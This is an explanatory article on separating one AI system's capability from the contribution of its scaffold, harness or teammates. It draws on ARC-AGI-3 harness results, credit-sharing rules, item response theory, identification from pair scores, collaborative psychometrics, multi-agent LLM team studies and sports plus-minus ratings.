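# Measuring one AI system's capability when it works with helpers and other agents

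## What it means to measure one member of a team

AI researchers find out what a system can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. In most current tests, the system works with a program that feeds it information and carries out its commands, with other AI agents, or with a person who uses it as an assistant, and the test gives one score for the whole group. Researchers in psychometrics (the science of mental tests) and economics studied how to find one member's part in a joint result long before AI agents existed, and much of the method comes from their work.

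### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and how the pieces move by experimenting. In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in a setup that suits OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Because the model was the same both times, it is unclear which score should count as the model's own.

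The setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had already tried both on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how they work. In the "Standard harness", every model gets the same minimal interface and decides for itself which notes to carry through a game. The "Provider Adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long (compaction). OpenAI had pressed for these two features in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep figuring out the game again. With both settings changed, an older model, GPT-5.6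 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

The September score of 99.9% depends on both the model and the harness. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features and reached only 38.3% (on a different set of games), so the features cannot produce a near-perfect score by themselves. The standard score doesn't measure the model alone either, because the standard harness is also software. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a test that discards this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage that their users don't impose. The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the opposite mistake by giving the 99.9% score without mentioning the harness.

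The gap also varies with the model's reasoning effort, so one can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort. At "low" it scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter, a difference of about 80 points. At "max" the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of about 36 points.

Comparisons between companies also become less reliable. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% by Faisal's account, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in that setup and 97.5% with an adapter. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, conceded that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, reasoning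 that the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal and minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. A reader who wants a single score has to decide first which of these they want to know.

### Models, scaffolds and partners

The *model* is the trained AI network, without the software, agents or people around it. The *scaffold*, also called a "harness", is the program that gives the model its tools, prompts, memory and retries. A *partner* is any agent, person or scaffold that the tested system works with.

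Leaderboards rarely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programmers, has 500 tasks from real software projects, and its leaderboard gives one percentage for each "run", meaning one model inside one scaffold. Bulut (2026) points out in *Model or Scaffold?* that readers cannot know whether a higher score reflects a better model or a better scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) says that the question of how much each contributes to a gain "is rarely answered directly".

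The main reason not to test the model alone is that there is little to test. A language model turns text into more text, and it cannot open a file or move a puzzle piece until some program acts on what it writes. Evaluators can question a bare model and infer from its answers how it would behave inside a scaffold, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that this inference rests on an assumption nobody has substantiated. An agent receives far longer and messier input than a questionnaire supplies. The paper acknowledges that its evidence against the assumption is preliminary.

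The other reason is that people use models with partners. OpenAI updated its coding scaffold, Codex, alongside GPT-6 Astra, and the makers of the coding agent Devin added the model to Devin the day it was released. Teams of agents are also becoming more common. A single model can take in only a limited amount of information at once, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how several leading laboratories now let users coordinate many copies of a model on one programming job. Teams tend to help when the work splits into independent pieces, but they can do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the last.

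A modest model can perform well with a good scaffold. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize contest that ran a compressed open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tried short sequences of moves and recorded in files which rules of the game they had confirmed and which they had ruled out. The entry scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The paper credits this result to many choices in design, inference and training together, rather than to any single component.

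The question matters most in a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a system can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, without its product safeguards, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judges that it meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Such a threshold applies to a model, but someone misusing the model will choose its partners, and may choose better ones than the testers did. A low score from a clumsy scaffold can therefore be falsely reassuring. The opposite error is also possible, because a strong team's high score can make one member look more dangerous than it is.

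### Three numbers for one system

If system A solves 40% of a set of tasks alone, helper B solves 30% alone, and the two solve 80% together, how good is A?

Someone who plans to run A by itself needs its solo score, 40. Someone who already has B and is considering adding A needs A's *marginal contribution*, the team's result with the system minus its result without it. Here that is the team's 80 points minus B's solo score of 30, or 50. When the helper is a person, evaluators call the same quantity "uplift". Someone who has to divide the 80 points between A and B, in order to assign payment or blame, needs a *credit share*, the part of a team's result that a stated rule assigns to one member. One common rule, the Shapley value from economics, gives A 45, because for a team of two it splits equally whatever the pair achieves above the sum of its members' solo scores.

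| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo score | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Marginal contribution | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Credit share (Shapley value) | 45 | 35 | 80 |

All three figures are correct, but only the credit shares add up to what the team achieved, because some tasks need both members. If each system either can or cannot solve a given task, then A and B working separately solve at most 70 of 100 tasks between them, even if they never solve the same one. The team solves 80, so at least 10 tasks are solved only when A and B work together. The team would lose these tasks if either member left, so they count toward both A's and B's marginal contributions, and adding those contributions counts them twice.

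Using one measure in place of another leads to errors. For example, a safety tester who reports A's solo score as the danger A adds to a group that already has B will understate that danger by 10 points.

A's marginal contribution also depends on the job and the rest of the team. If A gets a much stronger helper, one that solves 75% by itself and 78% with A, A's marginal contribution falls from 50 to 3 percentage points, though A hasn't changed. Mieczkowski and colleagues provide a real example, measuring speed instead of success. They compared teams of one to five copies of the same model with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, then s workers can finish it at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. For p = 0.9, a second worker raises that ceiling from 1 to 1.82, and a fifth raises it from 3.08 to 3.57. For p = 0.2, the second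 worker raises it only to 1.11. Although the workers are identical, the most that each can add depends on the job and on how many others are already there. The actual teams behaved much as the formula predicts. They gained most on the parallel jobs, though they still fell short of the ceiling there overall, and gained almost nothing on the serial ones.

### Ability as a hidden quantity

A's solo score has its own weakness because it depends on the tasks. Easier tasks would have given a higher number. Testers usually want to measure A's *ability*, its underlying level of skill, which should stay the same from one test to the next. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability in this sense as a latent property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. Testers don't observe a latent property directly, so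 they infer it from results.

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that makes the inference. It predicts success on a task from the test taker's ability and the task's difficulty, and puts both on one scale. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of succeeding. If the system's ability is 1 and the task's difficulty is 0, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 1/1.368, or 73%.

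The units are *logits*, or log-odds units. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, here 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of the odds equals the gap between ability and difficulty, which here is 1. Each further logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which changes the percentage a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends, so equal differences in percentage are not equal differences in ability. One logit takes a system from 50% to 73% and a second takes it to 88%, but a system at 95% gains only about 3 points from one more logit.

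In the running example, suppose all the tasks have difficulty 0. A's 40% then corresponds to an ability of −0.41 logits, B's 30% to −0.85, and the team's 80% to 1.39. The formula predicts that A, with its ability unchanged, would solve 83% of tasks that are two logits easier and 8% of tasks that are two logits harder.

In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand. Analysts give many systems the same tasks and search for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits the observed successes and failures. Only the gaps between them matter, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so where to put zero is a convention. A perfect score is awkward, because it fits any ability far enough above the hardest task. It puts a floor under the system's ability and no ceiling over it. (GPT-6.2 Astra's two percentages do not convert into logits this way in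 any case. An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how economically a player moves in comparison with people, and is not a plain share of tasks solved.)

Many analysts add a second number for each task, its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the task's difficulty. Bulut tested this addition on the 473 SWE-bench Verified tasks that some runs solved and others did not. The model with discrimination fitted the data better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from the simple model, so the simple formula works almost as well for ranking systems.

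It does assume that more skill always means more success and that nothing else about the system matters. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that tendencies matter too, since a fluent communicator with little inclination to manipulate people will probably do worse on a persuasion test than its skill would allow. Anyone who infers ability directly from that score will underestimate it, which is dangerous when the test is about harm.

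The formula also estimates the ability of whatever took the test. If that was a model in a scaffold, or A together with B, the estimate applies to the pair. The team's 1.39 logits are a valid measurement of the team, but the formula doesn't divide them between A and B. To divide them, an analyst needs results from other combinations or an assumption about how partners' abilities combine.

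## What team results can reveal about one member

The simplest assumption is that each system contributes a fixed number of points to any team it joins, and that a team's score is the sum of its members' points. If A and B always work together and score 5, A might contribute 1 point and B 4, or any other two numbers that sum to 5. Testing the same pair again would make the total more precise, but it wouldn't show how much each system contributed.

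Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In this example, the sum of A's and B's abilities is identified, but A's ability isn't.

### Three pairs and four pairs

A third system, C, is enough to separate them without having any system work alone. Suppose the pairs score AB = 5, BC = 7 and CA = 6. The total of 18 includes each system twice, so A + B + C = 9. Subtracting BC leaves A = 2, subtracting CA leaves B = 3, and subtracting AB leaves C = 4.

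Adding a fourth system and a fourth pair can make it impossible to determine each system's ability. Suppose the pairs AB, BD, DC and CA score 5, 8, 9 and 6. Abilities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 for A, B, C and D add up to these scores, but so do 3, 2, 3 and 6. Because every pair has one member from A and D and one from B and C, adding any constant to the abilities of A and D and subtracting it from those of B and C leaves every score the same. Systems within each group can still be compared. B scored 3 points more with D than with A, so D is 3 points better than A. By the same reasoning, C is 1 point better than B. But whether A is better than B can't be determined from these scores.

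Drawing each system as a point and each pair as a line shows why the three pairs determine A's ability, a, and the four pairs don't. Around the triangle, B is 5 − a, C is 7 − (5 − a) = 2 + a, and A is 6 − (2 + a) = 4 − a. Since A is also a, a = 2. Around the square, B is 5 − a, D is 3 + a, C is 6 − a, and A is a, which is true for any value of a. Each line flips the sign in front of a, so only a loop with an odd number of lines gives an equation that can be solved for a.

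When the lines connect all the systems, the pair scores determine every system's ability if and only if the drawing contains a loop with an odd number of lines (an "odd cycle"). If the drawing falls into separate pieces, each piece needs its own odd cycle. A solo test of any one system in a piece can replace that piece's odd cycle. In the square above, a single run of A with D would also be enough.

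The condition matters for a *crossed design*, in which each system works with several partners and each partner with several systems. When the partners are scaffolds, every line joins a model to a scaffold, so every loop has an even number of lines. Such a test can measure how much better one model is than another, but not any model's own level.

*Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) studies how much individual researchers and inventors contribute when only their joint output is visible, and gives a condition that applies to teams of any size. Under the sum rule, a person's contribution can be identified if and only if some weighted combination of the team results leaves only that person's contribution. For A in the triangle, that combination is (AB + CA − BC)/2. Bonhomme gives an example with five workers. Workers 3 and 5 each produce something alone, which gives their values directly. Worker 4's value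 then follows from a team of 3 and 4, worker 2's from a team of 2, 4 and 5, and worker 1's from a team of 1 and 2. If two people always appear together, their contributions can't be separated, whoever else is on the team.

The sum rule may also need an adjustment for team size. Bonhomme multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the number of members. If the factor for pairs is unknown, the triangle's scores determine only the ratio of the three abilities, 2 : 3 : 4. One solo test is then enough to determine the abilities themselves. If A scores 4 alone, the factor must be one half, so a pair scores the average of its members' abilities, which are 4, 6 and 8.

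Even when the data identify a member's ability, the estimate can be imprecise. If each pair's score has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the triangle's estimate of A's ability has a standard error of (√3/2)s, or about 0.87s. The error is larger for longer loops, reaching 1.5s with nine systems in a single loop. Bonhomme found that many economists and inventors had produced so little that estimates of their individual contributions were very noisy.

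The method assumes that who works with whom doesn't depend on the chance factors that affect the result. This assumption fails if people join a project because they know in advance that it will go well, since their estimates then include some of the project's luck. Testers can avoid the problem by assigning partners at random, but anyone who analyses teams that formed on their own has to argue that the problem is small.

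### When abilities do not add up

The triangle gave a neat answer partly because the sum rule was assumed to hold exactly. The scores 5, 7 and 6 would also fit three equally able systems, each worth 3, if A and B worked badly together and lost a point while B and C worked well together and gained one. A *pair effect* is the part of a team's result that comes from the particular combination, not from either member's average. Pair effects are plausible among people. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019) applied item response theory to speed-dating data and found mutual attraction that the two participants' individual properties did not adequately describe.

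Three scores can't determine three abilities and three pair effects. The square can test the sum rule, although it couldn't determine A's level. Under the rule, AB + DC must equal BD + CA, because each total includes every system once. If AB, DC, BD and CA scored 5, 12, 8 and 6, the totals would be 17 and 14, and the sum rule would be wrong for these systems unless noise could explain the gap. A good design therefore includes odd loops to measure abilities and even loops to check the rule. Running all six pairs of four systems provides both.

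Bonhomme found that the sum rule picked up real differences between individuals, among both economists and inventors. But it did not capture complementarity between the strongest people, who each contributed more when working with another strong colleague.

Other rules suit other kinds of work. If a job has two steps and each member does one, both must succeed. If every member must meet the same requirement, the team does as well as its weakest member. If the team hands everything to its stronger member, it does as well as that member. If members work separately and any correct answer counts, as when a computer can check the answers, the team fails only when everyone fails. The next table applies these rules to the earlier example, where A solved 40% of tasks alone and B solved 30%.

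| Rule | Team's chance of success | Prediction | A's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | P(A) × P(B) | 12% | −18 points |
| Weakest link | the smaller of the two | 30% | 0 |
| Average | half the sum | 35% | +5 |
| Best member | the larger of the two | 40% | +10 |
| Independent attempts | 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) | 58% | +28 |
| Sum | P(A) + P(B) | 70% | +40 |

The last column subtracts B's solo score of 30 from each prediction, and the results run from −18 points to +40.

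In the example, the team solved 80%, 22 points more than independent attempts would give. Researchers who study groups call this surplus *synergy* and a shortfall *process loss*, because the way the group worked kept it from doing everything its members could do. Which term applies depends on the baseline. A team that scored 50% would show synergy against the best-member rule but process loss against independent attempts.

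The 58% figure is too high because it treats A's and B's successes as unrelated, when in practice both do better on easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, A solves 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and B solves 55% and 5%. Their averages are still 40% and 30%, but independent attempts would now solve 86.5% of the easy tasks and 14.5% of the hard ones, or 50.5% overall. The rule has to be applied task by task, which requires knowing how hard each task is.

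Extra attempts have the opposite effect. If A and B each get two tries, success on each try is a matter of chance, and all tasks are equally hard, then independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.42², or 82%, of the tasks. Synergy would then not be needed to explain the observed 80%. Before crediting the partnership for the result, an evaluator should compare it with the same two systems working separately on the same budget.

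The rule also determines what pair scores can reveal about a member. When members make independent attempts, their failure rates multiply, so the logarithms of those rates add and three pairs are again enough. If AB fails on 42% of tasks, BC on 35% and CA on 30%, then A alone would fail on √(0.42 × 0.30 / 0.35), or 60%. Under the best-member rule, pair scores reveal less about the weaker systems. If A solves 40%, B 30% and C 20%, then AB and CA both score 40% and BC scores 30%. Those scores don't show whether B or C is better, or how bad the other one is. Similarly, pair scores on weakest-link tasks don't identify the strongest system.

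### Scoring people who work together

Educational testers faced these difficulties when schools began to value collaboration and wanted to grade it. In *Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Assessment of Cognitive Skills*, von Davier and Halpin (2013) complained that researchers still used tests designed for isolated individuals to assess what students learn from collaboration. They proposed measuring skills such as science and mathematics through joint tasks, and suggested several statistical models for the resulting data.

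Ordinary test models don't carry over because they assume independence. Halpin (2016), in *Assessing Outcomes and Processes of Student Collaboration*, sets out two versions of the assumption. Within one person, once the model takes account of ability, success on one question carries no further information about success on another. Between two people, once the model takes account of both abilities, one person's answers carry no further information about the other's:

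P(A's answers and B's answers) = P(A's answers) × P(B's answers)

The second version is reasonable for two students working in separate rooms, but not once they talk to each other. In the running example, it predicts that A and B are both right on 12% of tasks. But if they agree on one answer for each task and that answer is right 58% of the time, they are both right on 58% of tasks.

An analyst who scored each member as though it had worked alone would get both abilities wrong. In the Rasch model, with every task at difficulty 0, a 58% success rate corresponds to an ability of 0.32 logits, so A and B would both receive that estimate instead of the −0.41 and −0.85 from their solo scores. This would raise A's estimate by 0.73 logits and that of B, the weaker member, by 1.17. The analyst would also be too confident in the estimates, because the same team results would be counted twice.

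Halpin used the broken assumption as a baseline for measuring collaboration. The joint test counted an item as correct only if both partners answered it correctly, so two people who ignored each other would succeed at the rate P(A) × P(B). Any higher rate counted as successful collaboration. Halpin distinguished this scoring rule, which the test designer sets, from the strategy the pair chooses. Even under a strict scoring rule, two people can share every answer and so perform like independent attempts.

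In an early pilot, crowd workers answered one set of twelfth-grade mathematics items alone and another set in pairs, using online chat. Halpin used the solo results to estimate each person's ability, then checked which strategy could account for each pair's joint answers. The best-member rule fitted 16 of the 45 pairs, independent attempts fitted 13, and the weakest-link rule and no collaboration fitted 6 each. None of the four strategies fitted the remaining 4 pairs.

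The spread is informative, although the sorting is rough. Halpin asked how distinct the rules are, and the predictions of neighbouring rules are hard to tell apart on a short test. The solo test always came first and the two tests had different questions, so practice or an easier second test could have made some pairs look more collaborative than they were.

Halpin and Bergner (2018), in *Psychometric Models of Small Group Collaborations*, developed this approach into a model for pairs and illustrated it with pairs working on a twelfth-grade mathematics assessment. Halpin's published code, *cIRF functions*, contains the formula. It has a single weight, w, between 0 and 1:

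P(team) = w × (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − 2w) × P(A) × P(B)

When w is 1, this is the rule for independent attempts. When w is 0.5 it is the average, and when w is 0 both members must succeed. The weight is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

P(team) = P(A) × P(B) + w × [P(A) × (1 − P(B)) + P(B) × (1 − P(A))]

The bracket is the chance that exactly one member would have solved the task alone. The pair gets a share w of those tasks right, so w measures how often it chooses the answer of the member who was right. For A and B the bracket is 0.46, so a team score of 45% would mean w = (0.45 − 0.12)/0.46, or about 0.72.

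The same formula shows which tasks are worth giving to a pair. If both members would succeed alone, or neither would, the result hardly depends on w, so testers learn about collaboration mainly from tasks that only one member can do alone.

However, the model assumes that a pair never solves a task that neither could solve alone. A and B's 80% would require w = 1.48, which is impossible, so the model can't describe the case in which the partnership achieved most. An analyst has to look for such cases separately. The script for the paper's data example, *real data eg*, does this by simulating 500 sets of answers for each pair from the fitted model and flagging pairs whose real answers fit unusually badly.

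That script also tests whether the mathematics items were equally hard for people working alone and together, which is an assumption of the model. Two items were not, and the analysis drops them. The same check matters for AI tests because a task that is hard only because it exceeds one system's memory may become easy for two systems working together. Using the same difficulty rating in both cases would then attribute the improvement to the partners' skill.

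Solo tests avoid the problem that opened this section because they provide evidence about A and B beyond their joint results. But w describes the pair, so a low value could mean that A is bad at explaining, B is bad at listening, or the two don't suit each other. Telling these apart would require A's weights with other partners.

Working in a group can also distort a score that a member later earns alone. Webb, Nemer and colleagues (1997) gave students a series of science assessments, which they took first alone, then in groups, and finally alone again. The mix of abilities in a group had a major effect on the quality of its discussion and on students' scores. It also affected their scores on the final solo test. A solo score earned after group work therefore doesn't measure only the student's own ability. It also reflects what the student picked up from the group, and some students had better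 luck with their groups than others.

Testers can avoid this distortion with AI systems because they can erase a model's working memory between runs, which they can't do with a student. This works only if the scaffold doesn't save notes from the joint session. Other group effects remain. The joint result contains almost no information about a member's ability if someone else does all the talking, or if the group divides the work so that the member never handles the hard parts.

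### Which rule fits teams of AI agents

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether a team of language models performs as well as its best member when nobody assigns roles. The four models on each team first answered alone. They then held four rounds of open discussion, with the speaking order shuffled each time, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer.

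In one set of experiments, researchers gave one agent in a team the experts' reasoning about a task. They used tasks from psychologists' studies of human groups, such as Lost at Sea, in which the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. The score is the total distance from a US Coast Guard ranking, so lower is better. The expert agent scored 20.0 by itself, while its team scored 30.6, even though the instructions named the expert and told everyone to start from its ranking. Without those instructions, the team scored 31.8. In a similar exercise about a crash on the moon, the expert scored 14.8 and the team with the same instructions scored 25.4.

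The loss appeared when experts had to work with non-experts, and discussion alone did not cause it. When all four agents received the expert information, the team scored 19.1 on Lost at Sea and 16.2 on the moon exercise, close to a single expert. An AI model classified each conversation turn by type, and two people who checked a sample of 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. In two of the three tasks, teams did worse when non-experts proposed a middle position and better when they deferred to the expert. Lost at Sea, the third task, showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance.

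These teams did at least as well as the average of their members but worse than their best member, which places them between the average rule and the best-member rule. Two further results fit a tendency to average. The gap between the team and its best member grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents, as one would expect if each added agent reduces a lone expert's influence. An agent told to sabotage the team also did little damage, presumably because the others diluted its influence too.

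The second set of experiments used 100 problems from each of five question-answering benchmarks, and models that actually differed in what they knew. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the "told" condition, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on each problem.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, not told | Team, told | At least one member correct |
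|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues summarise these results as losses of 6.3% to 41.1% against the team's expert. Here, "expert" means whichever member got each problem right, so the comparison is with the last column, a score that no single model achieved. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the loss is (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or 41.1%. They add in their conclusion that the losses occurred "even when told who the expert is", but they calculated these figures from the teams that were not told. For the informed teams, the same formula gives losses of about 4% to 24%.

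The shortfall is much smaller when the teams are compared with the best single model. The uninformed teams trailed it by 2 points or less on four of the five benchmarks, which is within the noise for 100 problems, and the best-member rule describes them well on those four. On MATH-500, however, the team trailed by 10.5 points, and two of its four members solved fewer than 40% of the problems alone. The informed teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but this isn't quite a success for teamwork, because the researchers had used the models' results to identify the expert for each problem. No team in ordinary use would have that information.

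The last column also shows that treating the models' attempts as independent can overstate how often at least one of them is right. On MMLU Pro, the four models scored 86.5%, 80%, 73.5% and 69% alone. If their successes were unrelated, at least one model would be right on 99.8% of problems. The actual figure was 91.8%, because the models tended to fail on the same problems.

Pappu and colleagues contrast their teams with human groups, which they say reliably match their expert once the group knows who it is. They did not run any human teams, relying instead on earlier studies, mostly from the 1980s and 2002, whose participants did not face the same instructions, planted knowledge or voting procedure. The ranking experiments also used two small, inexpensive models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind the systems of late 2026. The contrast is plausible, but a direct test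 would need people and current models in one experiment.

The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but say they have not established this. Instructions also matter. An automatic search for better prompts cut the team's error on the moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert working alone, but the winning prompt essentially told the other agents to copy the expert.

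The procedure for combining answers also had a large effect. Without any hint about the expert, the same four models scored 14% on Humanity's Last Exam when they voted without discussion, 26% in a structured debate, 28% in open discussion and 31% when agents could abstain from a round. The relationship between members' solo abilities and the team's score therefore depends partly on the scaffold, and an analyst who estimates it under one procedure can't assume that it holds under another.

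## Experiments that move members between teams

A team may do well because of any of its members, the way they fit together, or luck. Rotation helps separate these explanations by moving one member through several teams. If each team does better than expected with that member, the member is probably the cause, because nothing else stays the same from one team to the next. Like the methods in the previous section, rotation works best when members are assigned to teams at random.

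### People who improve their teams

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) used rotation to find out whether some people improve a team by more than their own skill explains. They first tested people alone on three tasks. In Memory, people memorised words, pictures and short stories. In Optimization, they had 15 guesses to find the peak of a hidden function. Shapes tested pattern recognition, much like part of an IQ test.

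The participants then visited a laboratory twice and drew balls from a bag to decide which group of three they would join. Each draw put one stronger, one middling and one weaker performer in every group, which kept the groups' total skill similar. Everyone worked in four groups, two per visit. After dropouts and technical faults, the sample had 343 groups and 255 people, each of whom had worked in at least three of those groups.

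Testing each person in only one group would not have been enough, because all three members share the group's result. If a group beats its prediction by 0.3, each member gets the same 0.3, and the data don't show whether one of them caused it or the three got on well. Testing each person in a second group with different teammates begins to separate these explanations.

The analysis starts by predicting each group's score from its members' solo scores on the same task:

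G(g,k) = α(k) × S(g,k) + ε(g,k)

G(g,k) is the score of group g on task k, and S(g,k) is the sum of its members' solo scores on that task. α(k) is the weight that solo skill carries, and ε(g,k) is the surplus, the part of the score that skill does not explain. Averaging the surplus over the three tasks gives the group's overall surplus, T(g). A person's "team player index" is then the average surplus of the groups that person joined:

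T(g) = (1/3) × Σ ε(g,k), summed over the three tasks

β̂(i) = (1/4) × Σ T(g), summed over person i's four groups

Someone whose groups had surpluses of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 has an index of 0.1.

Four groups are too few to score an individual reliably. The index also picks up a quarter of the effect of each of the person's eight teammates. If people's effects simply add up and nobody meets the same teammate twice, a third of the variance in the index would come from teammates even if luck played no part. Weidmann and Deming therefore concentrated on how much people differ, and not on who the good team players are. For this they used one more equation:

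T(g) = β(i) + e(g,i)

β(i) is person i's true effect and e(g,i) is everything else about the group. If people really differ, the surpluses of one person's groups will tend to be high together or low together, and the strength of that tendency gives the standard deviation of β. The next table compares the results in the working paper, Weidmann and Deming (2020), with the version that appeared a year later, which dropped two controls for whether group members already knew each other.

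| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of β, controlling for task skill | 0.127 (p = 0.029) | 0.129 (p = 0.026) |
| Same, controlling for IQ instead | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Same, with no skill controls | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Average index as a predictor of success on a new task | 0.153 (p = 0.162) | 0.145 (p = 0.185) |

The working paper estimates that a person one standard deviation above average as a team player raises a group's score by 0.127 standard deviations, about 60% of the effect of the same increase in task skill. The researchers randomly reshuffled people among groups 5,000 times on a computer, and 2.9% of the shuffles produced a larger figure, giving a p-value of 0.029.

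The 0.244 covers everything a person brings to a group, including task skill, so someone choosing a new member would want that figure. The 0.127 covers only the part that a solo test misses. Task skill therefore explains about three quarters of the variance in people's total contributions (1 − 0.127²/0.244² = 0.73). Weidmann and Deming say it explains about half, but that is the drop in the standard deviation, not the variance.

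The evidence that the index measures a lasting trait is weaker. To check it, 85 groups also did a code-breaking task that was not used to calculate the index. The researchers had preregistered a plan to predict a group's score from its members' average index. The relation was positive but not significant. Groups with at least one strong team player did score higher (p = 0.041 in the published version), but the working paper calls that comparison exploratory and its cut-off somewhat arbitrary. The introduction nevertheless says that the new task validates the effect, which is more than the planned test supports.

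Another worry is that if a solo test misses some of a person's skill, that skill is counted in the surplus and looks like teamwork. When Weidmann and Deming used all three solo scores to predict each group result, the published estimate fell to 0.106 and was significant only at the 10% level. A further correction for noise in the tests raised it to 0.159. People testing AI systems have an advantage here because they can repeat a solo test as often as their budget allows.

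The index rose with people's scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, but it had no clear relation to IQ. In the Memory task, members split the work in 92% of cases so that each studied a different kind of material. People still remembered more of their own part when their randomly assigned teammates were good at reading emotions. Dividing credit by who did which part would have missed the teammates' influence.

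### Ratings from changing line-ups

Sports statisticians also rate individuals from team results, but they have to use whatever line-ups the coaches choose. A basketball player's plus-minus, as *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (2020) defines it, is the number of points the team scores while the player is on court minus the number it concedes. It flatters anyone with strong teammates. In 2004 Rosenbaum proposed a correction, adjusted plus-minus, which cuts games into stretches between substitutions and fits one equation to all of them:

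margin = sum of the team's ratings − sum of the opponents' ratings + chance

This is the sum rule from the previous section with the opponents subtracted, and the substitutions provide the rotation.

The correction fails when two players always appear together. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) gives the example of Henrik and Daniel Sedin, who were almost always on the ice together for the Vancouver Canucks. Their ratings have large errors, and if they had never played apart, the equation would have had no unique solution. Their ratings could be separated if just one of them regularly played without the other.

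The usual remedy is ridge regression, which Sill brought to basketball in 2010 and which has become the standard there, according to *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026). It adds a penalty for large ratings, so it always returns a single answer. Take the earlier pair, A and B, who always work together and score 5. Over n games, ridge regression chooses their ratings a and b to minimise

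n × (5 − a − b)² + λ × (a² + b²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For any given total, an even split makes a² + b² smallest, so both players get 5n/(2n + λ). With ten games and λ = 5, that is 2 each. The answer would be the same if A were worth 1 and B 4, or the other way round. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) calls it "intuitively correct" to give such a pair identical ratings. An even split is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but it comes from the penalty and not from the results.

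Adjusted plus-minus also misses pair effects. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (2024) points out that two players who excel together but do less well apart may both rank near the middle. Coaches' choices can distort the ratings too. If a coach rests the best players once a win looks certain, the substitutes' ratings partly reflect how teams play when little is at stake.

Online games have a similar problem, because players often join teams of strangers and the game needs a rating for each person to arrange fair matches. *TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the system Microsoft built for Xbox Live. The system stores an estimate of each player's skill, starting at 25, and the uncertainty of that estimate, starting at 8.33. A player's performance in a match is skill plus chance, a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher total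 wins. After each match the winners' estimates rise and the losers' fall. Within a team, each change is proportional to the square of the player's uncertainty, so if a newcomer's uncertainty is twice a teammate's, the newcomer's estimate changes four times as much.

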